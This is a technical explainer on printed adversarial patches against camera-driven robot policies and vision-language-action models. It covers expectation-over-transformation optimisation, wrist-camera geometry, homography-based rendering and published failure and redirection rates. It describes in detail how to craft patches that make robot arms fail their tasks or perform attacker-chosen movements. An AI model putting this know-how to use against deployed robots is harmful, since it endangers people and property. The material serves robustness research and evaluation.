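# Printed adversarial patches against robot policies with moving cameras, changing light and occlusion

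## What does a printed patch do to a robot that acts from camera images?

A printed adversarial patch is a picture whose colours an attacker has computed to make a neural network give a wrong output whenever the picture is in view. Researchers first made such patches against image classifiers, networks that name the object in a photograph. The same method works against the many robot arms that now run on a network that turns camera images into motor commands. A patch on the table can make such an arm miss its grasp, move off course, or carry out a movement the attacker chose in advance.

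A classifier gives one answer for one image, but a robot processes a long stream of images during a single task, and its own movements change what the next image contains. The camera is often mounted on the robot's hand, so the patch's size, angle and brightness in the image keep changing, and the gripper may hide it. Fooling the network once is therefore much easier than making the robot fail its task.

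### The loop from image to action

A visuomotor policy is a neural network that turns camera images, often together with the angles of the robot's joints, directly into motor commands. The camera takes an image, the network computes an action, the arm carries it out, and the loop repeats with a new image of the changed scene. For a single arm, an action is typically seven numbers: three for how far the hand moves along each axis, three for how it turns, and one for the gripper. A rollout is one complete run, from the starting position to success or timeout.

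Most of these policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their actions. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and, guided by the current image, refines them in steps into a planned movement. The robot executes only the first few actions of that plan before the network plans again (Chen, Xue and Chen, *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, 2024). A vision-language-action (VLA) model also takes a written instruction. It builds on a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. The best-known open example, OpenVLA, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot episodes (*OpenVLA*, 2024).

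Many policies predict an action chunk, a sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the network gets its next image. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) used chunks of 8 actions in simulation and 25 on a real two-armed robot that ran at 25 actions per second, so each set of images determined a full second of the real robot's motion. Chunking gives a patch fewer chances to corrupt an image, but each corrupted image affects the robot's motion for longer.

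### What each camera sees during a pick-and-place task

A robot's cameras can be third-person cameras, fixed in the room with a view of the arm and the workspace, or wrist cameras, which are mounted on the robot's hand and move with it. Suppose an arm takes about eight seconds to pick up a can and put it in a basket, and a patch lies flat on the table a hand's width from the can.

In the third-person image, the patch keeps the same position, size and angle for all eight seconds, except when the arm passes in front of it.

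The wrist image is another matter:

- **Approach (seconds 0 to 3).** The hand starts high above the table, and the patch is small and near the edge of the picture, or outside it. As the hand comes down the patch grows and slides across the picture. If the hand turns to line up with the can, the patch turns too. Fast motion blurs it, and the arm may throw a shadow on it.
- **Grasp (seconds 3 to 4).** The camera is now a few centimetres from the can. *SEVO* (2026), a paper on making manipulation policies more robust, describes the wrist view at this stage as increasingly dominated by the object's surface. Whatever remains of the patch is a cropped corner, perhaps behind a finger.
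- **Lift (seconds 4 to 5).** The table recedes and the patch shrinks again. The can stays put in the picture, because it moves with the camera, and it may hide the patch.
- **Place (seconds 5 to 8).** The hand travels to the basket and the patch drops out of view for good.

How much this matters depends on how heavily a policy relies on its wrist image, which varies a lot. *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (2022) recommended using the hand-mounted view alone where it shows enough of the scene, and adding an external view otherwise. *FoveaVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5, a VLA model with both views, placed almost all its image attention on the wrist view, so it could miss a target outside that view. Attention is weak evidence of influence, but a patch visible only to the external camera might well have little effect on such a policy. By contrast, *Octo* (2024) reports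 that its own general-purpose policy, trained on 800,000 robot trajectories, often did better after fine-tuning on the third-person view alone. The paper attributes this to the training data, only 27% of which included wrist images.

Policies with the same name can use different cameras, because the same design has several versions. The table lists the versions that matter most for patch attacks. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks for a single arm, and ALOHA is a real robot with two arms.

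| Policy and setting | Third-person view | Wrist view | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | one | none | *OpenVLA* |
| OpenVLA-OFT (a faster, retuned OpenVLA) on LIBERO | one | none in one version, one in another | Kim and colleagues |
| π0 on LIBERO | one | one | Kim and colleagues |
| π0, ACT and others on ALOHA | one, from above | two | Kim and colleagues |
| Octo | yes | optional | *Octo* |
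| Diffusion policy on LIBERO | one | none | Kim and colleagues |
| Diffusion policy on other simulated tabletop tasks | one, from the side | one | Chen and colleagues |

Much of the early evidence comes from attacks on OpenVLA with a fixed camera. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked four variants of OpenVLA in simulation, and their real arm used one fixed webcam with a shoulder view. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation Facing Threats*, attacked OpenVLA and another VLA model, LLaRA. The high failure rates these papers report for OpenVLA were measured with a fixed camera, so they are very little evidence of how a patch affects a policy that uses a wrist camera. Chen and colleagues did attack policies with a wrist view, but they optimised their patch only on the side view, and the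 wrist camera saw it only during the test. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) accounts for the moving camera more fully. It models perspective and occlusion in both views during optimisation and tests the resulting patch on five policies.

### From optimised pixels to a sheet of paper

Training a network uses the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, to adjust the weights so that the error shrinks. The gradient can also be calculated for the input pixels. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that makes the output worse, until it is badly wrong. The changes can be tiny. When Chen and colleagues altered each pixel by at most 3% of its range, the success rates of several diffusion policies fell from more than 80% to zero. Random noise of the same strength had little effect.

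That attack needs control of the image between the camera and the network, which a visitor to the room does not have. A patch is the version that such a visitor can print. It gives up on being invisible and leaves most of the image alone, and in exchange the colours inside its small area can be anything a printer will produce. Cheng and colleagues write the attacked image as

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + \delta \odot m$$

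where $x$ is the camera image, $\delta$ is the patch, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker searches for the $\delta$ that minimises a loss, a number that gets smaller as the policy's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. In practice a program pastes the patch into a recorded image, computes the gradient, shifts the patch's colours a little, clips them back to the valid range, and moves on to another image.

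The same printed patch has to work throughout the task. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) includes this in its definition, which requires a single patch of limited area to do well on average over many images and random placements. Expectation over transformation (EOT) extends this average to changes in angle, size and lighting. Wang and colleagues tested small patches, covering 3% to 10% of the image, and found that larger ones caused more failures. Chen and colleagues placed squares 6 centimetres wide on a simulated table.

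The loss needs more care for a robot than for a classifier, which is wrong as soon as any wrong label scores highest. OpenVLA sorts each of its seven action numbers into one of 256 bins, and Wang and colleagues point out that moving a number into the neighbouring bin changes it by only about 0.007, which has almost no effect on the arm. Their main attack therefore pulls each number towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any large error will do. In a targeted attack, the loss pulls the output towards an action the attacker has chosen, such as always moving left.

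### What the attacker knows

Cheng and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the policy's weights and can compute gradients directly, and a black-box attacker as one who has no more access than an ordinary user. In their tests, LLaRA failed 14.0% of its rollouts on average with no attack. White-box patches raised the failure rate to at least 63.3% on each of 14 simulated tasks, while patches made with less access added at most 19.5 percentage points on any task.

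An attacker without access to the policy's weights still has some options. VLA models are built from vision-language models that anyone can download, so the attacker can optimise a patch on the vision-language model and hope that it transfers to the VLA. The attacker can also query the policy. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies an attacker who submits images and instructions, sees only the predicted actions, and uses them to try to steer the robot to a chosen action.

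What the attacker knows about the scene also matters. The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* cannot alter the robot's state or its instruction, but can optimise the patch over a varied set of observations. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the 2024 one, despite the shared surnames) criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to the robot's entire trajectory. Its attacker gets only a short opening part of the trajectory and must make a fixed patch from that.

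### Two outcomes that share one name

An attacker may want the robot to fail at its task or to do something the attacker chose, and each goal needs its own measure. The task failure rate under attack is the share of rollouts in which the robot does not complete its own task, or one minus the success rate. The redirection rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot does what the attacker chose. An arm that freezes halfway counts only towards the failure rate, while an arm that swings left as the attacker chose, then recovers and completes its task, counts only towards the redirection rate.

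Papers use "attack success rate" both for how often a patch makes the robot fail its task and for how often it redirects the robot to a chosen movement, sometimes without saying which they mean. Wang and colleagues (2024) use "failure rate" for their simulated results but report an "attack success rate" above 43% for the real arm, which their introduction lists as a task failure rate. The patch in that test aimed at no particular movement, so the figure can only be a failure rate. A redirection rate of 43% would be a far more impressive result. Wang and colleagues also score their targeted attack by task failures, so the word "targeted" doesn't show that a figure measures redirection.

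Failure rates also need to be compared with a baseline. On LIBERO's long tasks, OpenVLA failed 46.3% of rollouts without a patch and 72.8% with one of the patches that Wang and colleagues made from real-world data. Assuming that every rollout that failed without the patch would also have failed with it, the patch caused about half of the remaining rollouts to fail.

### Why a random patch belongs in every test

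Even the corrected figure combines the harm from the patch's optimised pattern with the harm from adding an unfamiliar object to the scene. A policy trained on tidy demonstrations may do worse with any strange object on the table, whatever its colours. To separate the two effects, the experimenter repeats the test with an unoptimised-patch control, a random patch of the same size in the same place, and attributes to the optimisation only the harm beyond what the random patch causes.

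Comparing an optimised patch with a random-noise patch can change how a result should be read. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. One diffusion policy succeeded in 86% of rollouts with no patch, 12% with a random-noise patch and 2% with the optimised patch. At 50 rollouts per condition, the last two figures are six successes and one, too small a difference to show that the optimisation added anything. Another diffusion policy, which moved a can between bins, went from 98% to 90% with random noise and to 16% with the optimised patch, so the optimisation clearly caused most of the drop. In the LIBERO tests by Wang and colleagues, random noise raised the average failure rate only from 23.5% to 28.3%, while their strongest patch raised it to 100%.

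Random noise may be too weak a control. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their optimised patches closely resembled the joints of a robot arm, and they suspect that the models have learned to respond to the appearance of the robots in their training data. If so, an ordinary photograph of a robot's elbow might do some of the same harm without optimisation, and would be a stricter control.

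## How does expectation over transformation work, and how well did it hold up on image classifiers?

A patch optimised on one recorded image is fitted to that image's exact pixels and may not work once the camera moves. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which dates from 2017, instead optimises the patch on average over many sampled views. *AdvScene* (2026), a paper on testing patches in reconstructed real scenes, still describes EOT as the common way to make patches robust.

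### Why early attacks faded when the camera moved

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, slightly altered the pixels of ordinary photographs, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They gave the photos to Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The conditions made the attack easier, because the researchers pointed the phone roughly straight at the page and a program used markers in the corners to crop and straighten each picture.

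Kurakin and colleagues took the altered images that fooled the network as digital files and measured the share that it labelled correctly after printing and photographing, which they called the destruction rate. No pixel could change by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. The destruction rate was 12.5% for a crude attack that changes all the pixels in a single step, and 72.2% for one that takes many small steps towards the least likely label. They suggest that many small steps produce subtler patterns, which a camera wipes out more easily. In separate digital tests, changing brightness or contrast did little harm to most attacks, but blur, noise and image compression could raise the destruction rate of the many-step attacks to 80% to 90%.

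Small shifts of the image also weaken adversarial attacks. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), an attacker had to make the change to an image about 3 to 26 times larger, depending on the network and the method, to fool a network that received a cropped or shifted version.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made the sceptics' case in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO, a detector that finds and names the objects in a picture. At 0.5 metres, one many-step attack cut YOLO's detection rate to 45% of its rate for unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres the figure was 96%, but YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so this comparison is weak. Another attack, built against a traffic-sign classifier, worked better at 1.5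 metres than at 0.5, probably because its pattern was coarser. Each pattern seemed to have its own best distance. When the group drove a car towards altered signs, YOLO's only clear error was to label one sign a sports ball in two frames.

A car sees a sign from many distances, so Lu and colleagues argued that a majority vote over the frames would correct such errors. They wrote that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make patterns that worked under most viewing conditions. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) cite this work in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* as an example of researchers concluding that physical attacks were no threat.

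But the attacks that produced the stop-sign patterns did not account for distance. The experiment showed that ordinary attacks are fragile but left open whether an attack built for changing distance would be fragile too. The group raised that question itself. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), by three of its members, reported physical objects that fooled detectors, though the method needed large changes to the image.

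### The objective

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the changing view inside the optimisation. Their attacker looks for

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original picture or surface, and $x'$ is the attacker's altered version. A transformation $t$ is one way of viewing it, such as turned by 10 degrees, a fifth larger and slightly darker. $T$ is the distribution from which the program draws these transformations, and $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over them. $P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label $\hat{y}$ when given the transformed picture. The second term keeps the change inconspicuous. In it, $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions look, on a colour scale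 designed to match human perception, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, adapted this to a separate printed object:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T,\, l \sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ transforms the patch $p$ according to $t$ and pastes it into the image $x$ at location $l$. The average now also runs over a set of background images $X$ and a distribution of locations $L$, so the patch has to work across backgrounds and positions. The objective no longer includes a term for inconspicuousness, because the patch need not resemble an innocent object. An attack on a robot policy can keep this average and replace the log-probability with a loss on the policy's actions.

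### One optimisation step

No program can compute an average over infinitely many views exactly. But the distribution of views does not depend on the patch, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a random sample of $B$ views gives an unbiased estimate:

$$\nabla_p \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(p))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} M_i^{\top} \, \nabla f(M_i p + b_i)$$

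The function $f$ is whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as the log-probability of the chosen label. One step goes like this:

1. The program draws $B$ random transformations, each a combination of angle, size, position and brightness, and pairs each with a background image.
2. It renders the patch under each transformation. Every camera pixel is a weighted sum of patch pixels plus a constant, which gives the image $M_i p + b_i$. The matrix $M_i$ records which patch pixels contribute to which camera pixel, and $b_i$ holds the background and any added light.
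3. It runs the network on each of the $B$ images and computes how a small change in every camera pixel would alter $f$.
4. It multiplies each of these gradients by $M_i^{\top}$, which carries them back to the patch. Each patch pixel collects the gradients of all the camera pixels that show it.
5. It averages the $B$ results, updates the patch's colours as in any patch attack, and starts again with newly drawn transformations.

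Averaging over views keeps colour changes that help in most of them and cancels out those that help in some but hurt equally in others.

The number of views sampled at each step can be small. Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step for their three-dimensional objects and, because rendering was slow, reused up to 32 from the previous step. Morgulis and colleagues, who made altered speed-limit signs, drew a new batch at every step and got similar results with 32 to 256 views. Over 3,000 steps, even batches of 32 add up to 96,000 random views.

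### What a wider range of views costs

Suppose a round patch has a centre and three equal sectors, and each of these four parts can have any shade from −1 (black) to +1 (white). Suppose also that the network's error grows with a score equal to 4 times the shade of the centre, minus 2 times the shade in the top position, plus 2 times the shade in each of the lower left and lower right positions. The patch may appear upright, or turned by one third or two thirds of a circle. Each third of a turn moves every sector into the next position.

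An attacker who optimises for the upright view alone paints the top sector black and everything else white, which gives the highest possible score, 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10. After a third of a turn, the top sector is white and the black sector is where a white one should be, so each contributes −2 and the score falls to 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 2.

EOT averages the gradient over the three views. The sector that starts at the top has gradients of −2, +2 and +2. Their mean is positive, so the program paints the sector white. The same holds for the other two sectors, and the resulting all-white patch scores 4 − 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 however it is turned.

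| Pattern | Upright | One third of a turn | Two thirds of a turn | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the upright view | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Averaged over all three views | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Optimizing the patch over three views instead of one lowered its score by 4 points in the upright view and raised it by 4 points in each of the others. Whether that makes a better attack depends on the score needed to fool the network. If any score above 5 is enough, the averaged patch succeeds in all three views, while the patch tuned to the upright view succeeds in only one. If the score must be above 7, the tuned patch still succeeds in one view and the averaged patch in none, so a patch with the better average can be the worse attack.

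The range of transformations can also be too wide for any pattern to work. If the centre has no weight and the top position counts −4 instead of −2, a pattern tuned to the upright view still scores 8, but every possible pattern averages exactly zero over the three views. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that no image could remain adversarial under a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

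A real network has thousands of inputs and isn't linear, so an attacker has far more room to find a pattern that works tolerably from every viewpoint. But the image has to be changed more to survive a wider range of transformations. According to Athalye and colleagues, an image that has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller change than one that has to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together. In their experiments, the average change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the surfaces of three-dimensional objects, which had to work from any side, than for flat images seen over a modest range of angles. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the factor of a hundred doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the wider range of views.

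An attacker can make a subtle attack work across a wider range of views by making it more visible. A patch already uses the full range of colours, so the attacker must print it larger or accept a weaker effect. Brown and colleagues found that a patch that must produce a chosen label on an unfamiliar network, in any image and at any location, has to be significantly larger than an attack that only needs to cause a misclassification in one image at one location. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, describes a persistent trade-off between effectiveness, robustness to changing conditions, and stealth.

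### The first results on classifiers

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception v3, first in simulation and then with two objects made on a colour 3D printer. Each attack had to make the classifier output a specific wrong label, chosen at random.

| Test | Range of views | Views with the attacker's label | Views with the correct label | Correct label without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
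| 1,000 flat images, simulated, 1,000 views each | size 0.9 to 1.4, rotation up to 22.5° either way, position, slight changes of brightness, noise | 96.4% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| 200 textured objects, simulated, 100 views each | any rotation, camera distance 2.5 to 3.0, position, plain backgrounds | 83.4% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photos | photographers walked around it | 82% | 2% | 100% |
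| Printed baseball, 100 photos | photographers walked around it | 59% | 10% | 100% |

The share of photos given the attacker's label corresponds to a robot policy's redirection rate. The share given any wrong label corresponds to its failure rate and is much higher, at 98% for the turtle and 90% for the baseball. The other wrong labels were often close to the target. The turtle's target was "rifle", for example, and its next most common label was "revolver".

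The printed turtle fooled the classifier almost as reliably as the simulated one, and it still received the wrong label in very different lighting. The printer reproduced colours badly, but the optimisation had allowed for this by including random colour errors among the transformations. The printed baseball did clearly worse, and two objects are too few to show which result is typical. Results also varied between objects in simulation, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points.

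The simulated camera distance varied by a factor of only 1.2, and the size of the flat images by a factor of about 1.6. A wrist camera moving down to a can passes through a much wider range of distances. Athalye and colleagues note that EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution of transformations.

Brown and colleagues made a round patch meant to make classifiers label any photograph "toaster". They trained it on five ImageNet classifiers at once and tested each patch size by digitally inserting the patch at random places in 400 test images. For a black-box attack, they trained patches on four of the networks and tested them on the fifth. As a control, they used a photograph of a real toaster of the same size, which fooled the networks far less often than the patches did. They reported success rates as curves against patch size, so the paper has no single figure to compare with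 the turtle's 82%.

The physical evidence in that paper is a demonstration. The VGG16 classifier labelled a photo of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed sticker was placed beside the banana. The patch also worked on a phone app it had not been optimised against, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The printable version comes with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, which is a real restriction on a patch meant to work from many angles.

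Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because a classifier must give a photograph one label even when it shows several things. The network therefore learns to find the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object. They expected an object detector to label the same patch a toaster and still detect the other objects. If they are right, some of the patch's effect depends on the classifier having to choose one label. A robot policy must instead produce a movement that depends on where the can is, so a conspicuous patch may not override the can as completely as it overrides the banana.

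### Measurements on newer networks

Inception v3 and VGG16 are about ten years old. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and compute how the squares relate to one another. These are also vulnerable to patches. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on defending such networks, tested the patch of Brown and colleagues on a standard model, ViT-B/16. The defence raised accuracy on patched ImageNet images by 75.2 percentage points to 78.8%, which implies an accuracy of about 3.6% without it. Because the defence randomly transforms parts of the input, an attacker who knows about it can include those transformations in EOT's average. Athalye and colleagues report that EOT gets around defences of this kind, so accuracy may fall below 78.8% against such an attacker.

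*Vision Transformers* (2025) applied a patch attack developed for older convolutional networks to transformers that classify whether a picture shows a person. The accuracy of one ViT-B/16 model fell from 99.4% to 33.4%. Across the transformers tested, the share of pictures in which the patch hid the person ranged from 40% to more than 99%, and the paper links the difference to how each model was pre-trained.

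These are digital tests, with the patch pasted into stored images. Recent tests with printed patterns mostly concern traffic signs and people:

- *The Outline of Deception* (2025) photographed altered signs from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side, and found similar success at all three angles.
- *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that patches against person detectors generally lost strength as the camera moved away, and calls their physical performance erratic. The detector also became less sure of people without any patch, so distance alone explains some of its misses.
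- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested printed squares 24 centimetres wide and found them more effective at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres.

The last two results needn't conflict. A patch can be too close as well as too far away. The stop-sign patterns of 2017 each had a best distance, and EOT may have widened the useful range without making it unlimited. A success rate averaged over separate photos also doesn't show the order in which a moving camera reaches the good and bad distances. *AdvScene* similarly argues that EOT improves how an attacker makes a patch, but that the patch's effect once it is on the wall depends on the camera's path, its distance and the surroundings, which need to be tested separately.

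### Which conditions need to vary

If every added condition has a drawback, an attacker should vary only the conditions that matter. In *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, Wiyatno and Xu (2019) identified which conditions mattered for a system closer to a robot than a classifier is. They attacked GOTURN, a network that follows a person through a video by predicting where the person has moved in each frame. They used a poster that was supposed to make the tracker lock onto it and stay there when the person walked past.

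They optimised the posters entirely in a simulator, with 20 random scenes per step for 1,000 steps, and averaged each result over 10 posters. To measure strength they compared how well the tracker's box overlapped the person in front of the optimised poster and in front of an ordinary one. A drop in overlap of 0.2 meant a disturbed tracker that recovered, while a drop above 0.4 meant that it lost the person for good. They then widened or narrowed the range of one condition at a time:

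| Condition | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Background, appearance of the person | little difference, whether more or less varied |
| Lighting | little difference with less variety, much slower progress with more |
| Camera position and angle | notable differences in strength; wider ranges need more steps |
| Person's position | faster and stronger when fixed in front of the poster's centre |
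| Poster at half size | the attack failed |

An attacker could therefore use less computation on varying backgrounds and people, and more on varying the camera's position, and the lighting if it will change. As long as each step had at least about 20 scenes, the number per step mattered less than the total over the whole optimisation. These results come from one tracker, GOTURN, in one simulator, and a robot policy might well be more sensitive to its background. The importance of the camera's position is most likely to carry over, since position determines which pixels the patch occupies.

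Wiyatno and Xu then showed their posters on a 50-inch television to a real drone running the tracker. They labelled the runs by hand, counting a run as a strong success if the tracker jumped to the poster and stayed there even when something briefly blocked it. With the drone stationary, 57 of 80 runs were strong successes. When the drone used the tracker's output to follow the person, only 6 of 18 were. The comparison is rough because conditions varied between runs, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

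They blame the drop on motion blur, uneven light and reflections from the screen, none of which their simulation included, and they expected a more realistic simulator to let EOT account for them. Better rendering might not recover all of the loss, though. In many of the runs where the drone was following the person, the poster briefly pulled the tracker away, but the drone's momentum carried it onwards and the tracker found the person again.

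## What happens to a flat patch when the camera rides on the wrist?

On the wrist, as on the drone, the network's own output moves the camera. As the camera moves, its distance and angle to the printed patch determine how many pixels the patch covers in the network's input, so much of what happens to the patch follows from geometry.

### How distance and tilt set the patch's size in the image

A simple model of a camera needs one number, the focal length in pixels:

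$$f = \frac{W/2}{\tan(\alpha/2)}$$

Here $W$ is the width of the image in pixels and $\alpha$ is the camera's field of view. An image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for these networks, with a 60-degree field of view has $f = 112/0.577 \approx 194$ pixels. A square patch with side $s$, seen face-on from a distance $d$, spans

$$w = \frac{f s}{d}$$

pixels. A 10 cm patch therefore spans 24 pixels at 80 cm and 78 pixels at 25 cm. Its share of the image rises from 1.2% to 12%, because the area grows with the square of the width.

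Now let the patch lean back by an angle $\varphi$ while the camera still points at its centre. A point on the patch that lies $X$ to the side of the centre and $Y$ above it appears at

$$u = \frac{f X}{d + Y \sin\varphi}, \qquad v = \frac{f Y \cos\varphi}{d + Y \sin\varphi}$$

pixels from the middle of the image. The cosine squeezes the patch in one direction only. If the patch is small compared with its distance, both denominators stay close to $d$, and the area shrinks by the factor $\cos\varphi$. A tilt of 60 degrees halves the area, and a tilt of 80 degrees leaves about 17% of it.

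| Distance | Face-on | Tilted by 60° | Tilted by 80° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 24 × 24 pixels, 1.2% of the image | 24 × 12, 0.6% | 24 × 4, 0.2% |
| 50 cm | 39 × 39, 3.0% | 39 × 19, 1.5% | 39 × 7, 0.5% |
| 25 cm | 78 × 78, 12.0% | 78 × 39, 6.0% | 78 × 13, 2.1% |

The distant, steeply tilted patch covers 98% fewer pixels than it does close up and face-on. It is 4 pixels high, a quarter the height of the 16-pixel squares into which a network like ViT-B/16 divides its input.

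Distance also affects how much of the patch's detail the camera can capture. One camera pixel covers about 4 mm of the patch at 80 cm and 1.3 mm at 25 cm. A camera needs at least two pixels to show a dark stripe next to a light one, so at 80 cm, stripes narrower than about 4 mm blur into an even grey. A finely detailed pattern can work close up but disappear from far away. A coarse pattern is visible at both distances but makes little use of the extra pixels in the close view.

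Tilt here means the angle between the camera's viewing direction and a line perpendicular to the patch. When a wrist camera looks straight down at a table, the tilt is zero, and a square patch lying on the table appears undistorted anywhere in the picture. Tilt therefore doesn't hinder the attack during a plain top-down grasp. It matters when the hand comes in from the side, when the camera is mounted at an angle on the hand, or when the patch hangs on a wall.

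The camera also sees less of the table as the hand approaches. With the same 60-degree camera looking straight down, the picture covers a 92 cm width of table from 80 cm up, but only 29 cm from 25 cm up. A 10 cm patch centred 20 cm to the side of the camera's aim is well inside the first picture and entirely outside the second. Unless the patch lies close to the object the hand is reaching for, it tends to leave the picture just as it would have become large.

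### Pasting the patch at random

EOT averages over views, which the attacker's program has to generate. The method that needs the least computation pastes the patch into stored images after a random affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, resize and shear it (slant a square into a parallelogram). Affine transformations keep parallel edges parallel, but the sides of a real patch appear to converge when it is close and tilted. At 25 cm and 60 degrees, the near edge of the 10 cm patch is 94 pixels wide and the far edge is only 66. At 80 cm the same edges are 26 and 23 pixels wide, so the affine method is good for distant patches and poor for near ones.

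Chen and colleagues used random affine pasting against diffusion policies. They shifted the patch by up to 40% of the image, rotated it by up to 45 degrees in either direction and sheared it by up to 50 degrees. They list size among the conditions a patch should withstand, but they set the scaling range from 1 to 1, which means no scaling. Rotating and shearing the patch don't change its area, so it covered about 4% of the image throughout training.

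The shortcut is reasonable for the fixed side camera on which they optimised the patch, but their policies also received a wrist image during the tests. Three of their four tasks used images 84 pixels wide and a training patch 17 pixels wide. If the wrist camera had a 60-degree field of view, the 6 cm patch on the table would span about 5 pixels from 80 cm away and 17 pixels from 25 cm, so the training size would match only the end of the approach.

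Across the eight policies that Chen and colleagues tested, average success fell from 93% without a patch to 72% with a random-noise patch and 50% with the optimised one. About half of the drop therefore came from putting any noisy square on the table. The two policies that moved a can between bins accounted for 70% of the further drop from optimisation, while one policy for lifting a block succeeded in every rollout, with either patch or none. They did not try a wider range of sizes, so it is unknown whether resizing would have helped.

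*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on defending VLA models, includes random resizing in its version of EOT, but only by a factor of 0.9 to 1.1, along with turns of up to 30 degrees and mild perspective distortion. Its simulated patch covers 5% of the image, and the printed patches in its real-robot tests had sides of 5 to 20 cm. In the worked example, a 10 cm patch covers 5% of the image at a distance of 39 cm. Scaling it by 0.9 to 1.1 simulates camera distances from 43 to 35 cm, while the hand in the example travels from 80 to 25 cm.

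### Using one homography for a camera that stays put

A homography is the three-by-three matrix that maps points on a flat surface to their places in a camera image. The equations for $u$ and $v$ already define one:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} f & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & f\cos\varphi & 0 \\ 0 & \sin\varphi & d \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $H$ by the column $(X, Y, 1)$ and dividing the first two results by the third gives the image position of the point $(X, Y)$ on the patch. If neither the camera nor the patch moves, $H$ stays the same for the whole task. An attacker can recover it from one photograph of a blank sheet placed where the patch will go, because the sheet's four corners determine the matrix. The warped patch then has the right shape, including the difference in apparent length between its near and far edges.

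Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, used homographies and a colour calibration to optimise a patch for a real SO-101, a small robot arm. They followed *TRAP* (2026), an earlier attack on VLA models that write out their reasoning before they act. The user asked for a toy bee, and the patch, printed and fixed to a wall, was supposed to make the arm pick up a watch. The patch succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch from an older optimisation method in the same spot. With so few trials, the gap could be chance. The two patches also came from different training procedures, so the comparison doesn't measure what the homographies contributed.

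With a camera on the wrist, $H$ changes in every image. A matrix measured once is correct for one instant of the task.

### Computing the view from the camera's position

A simulator has the exact position of the wrist camera at every step, so a program can compute a new homography for each image. *One Patch, Many Policies* describes how, for a square patch with 25 cm sides:

1. The program picks a recorded moment from a demonstration, with the positions of the robot, its cameras and the objects.
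2. It places the four corners of the patch in the scene, beneath the object that the robot has to move first, and projects each corner into the image with that camera's own projection matrix.
3. The four projected corners determine the homography for this image.
4. For every camera pixel inside the projected outline, the program uses the inverse of the homography to look up the matching point on the patch and blends the nearest patch colours.
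5. It does the same for the other camera, so that the wrist image and the third-person image show one sheet in one place.

The blending in step 4 lets the gradient flow back from both images to the patch's colours. The program also compares depths, so that nearer objects hide the patch. Only the patch's rotation on the table, brightness and contrast remain random. Distance and tilt come from movements the robot actually made.

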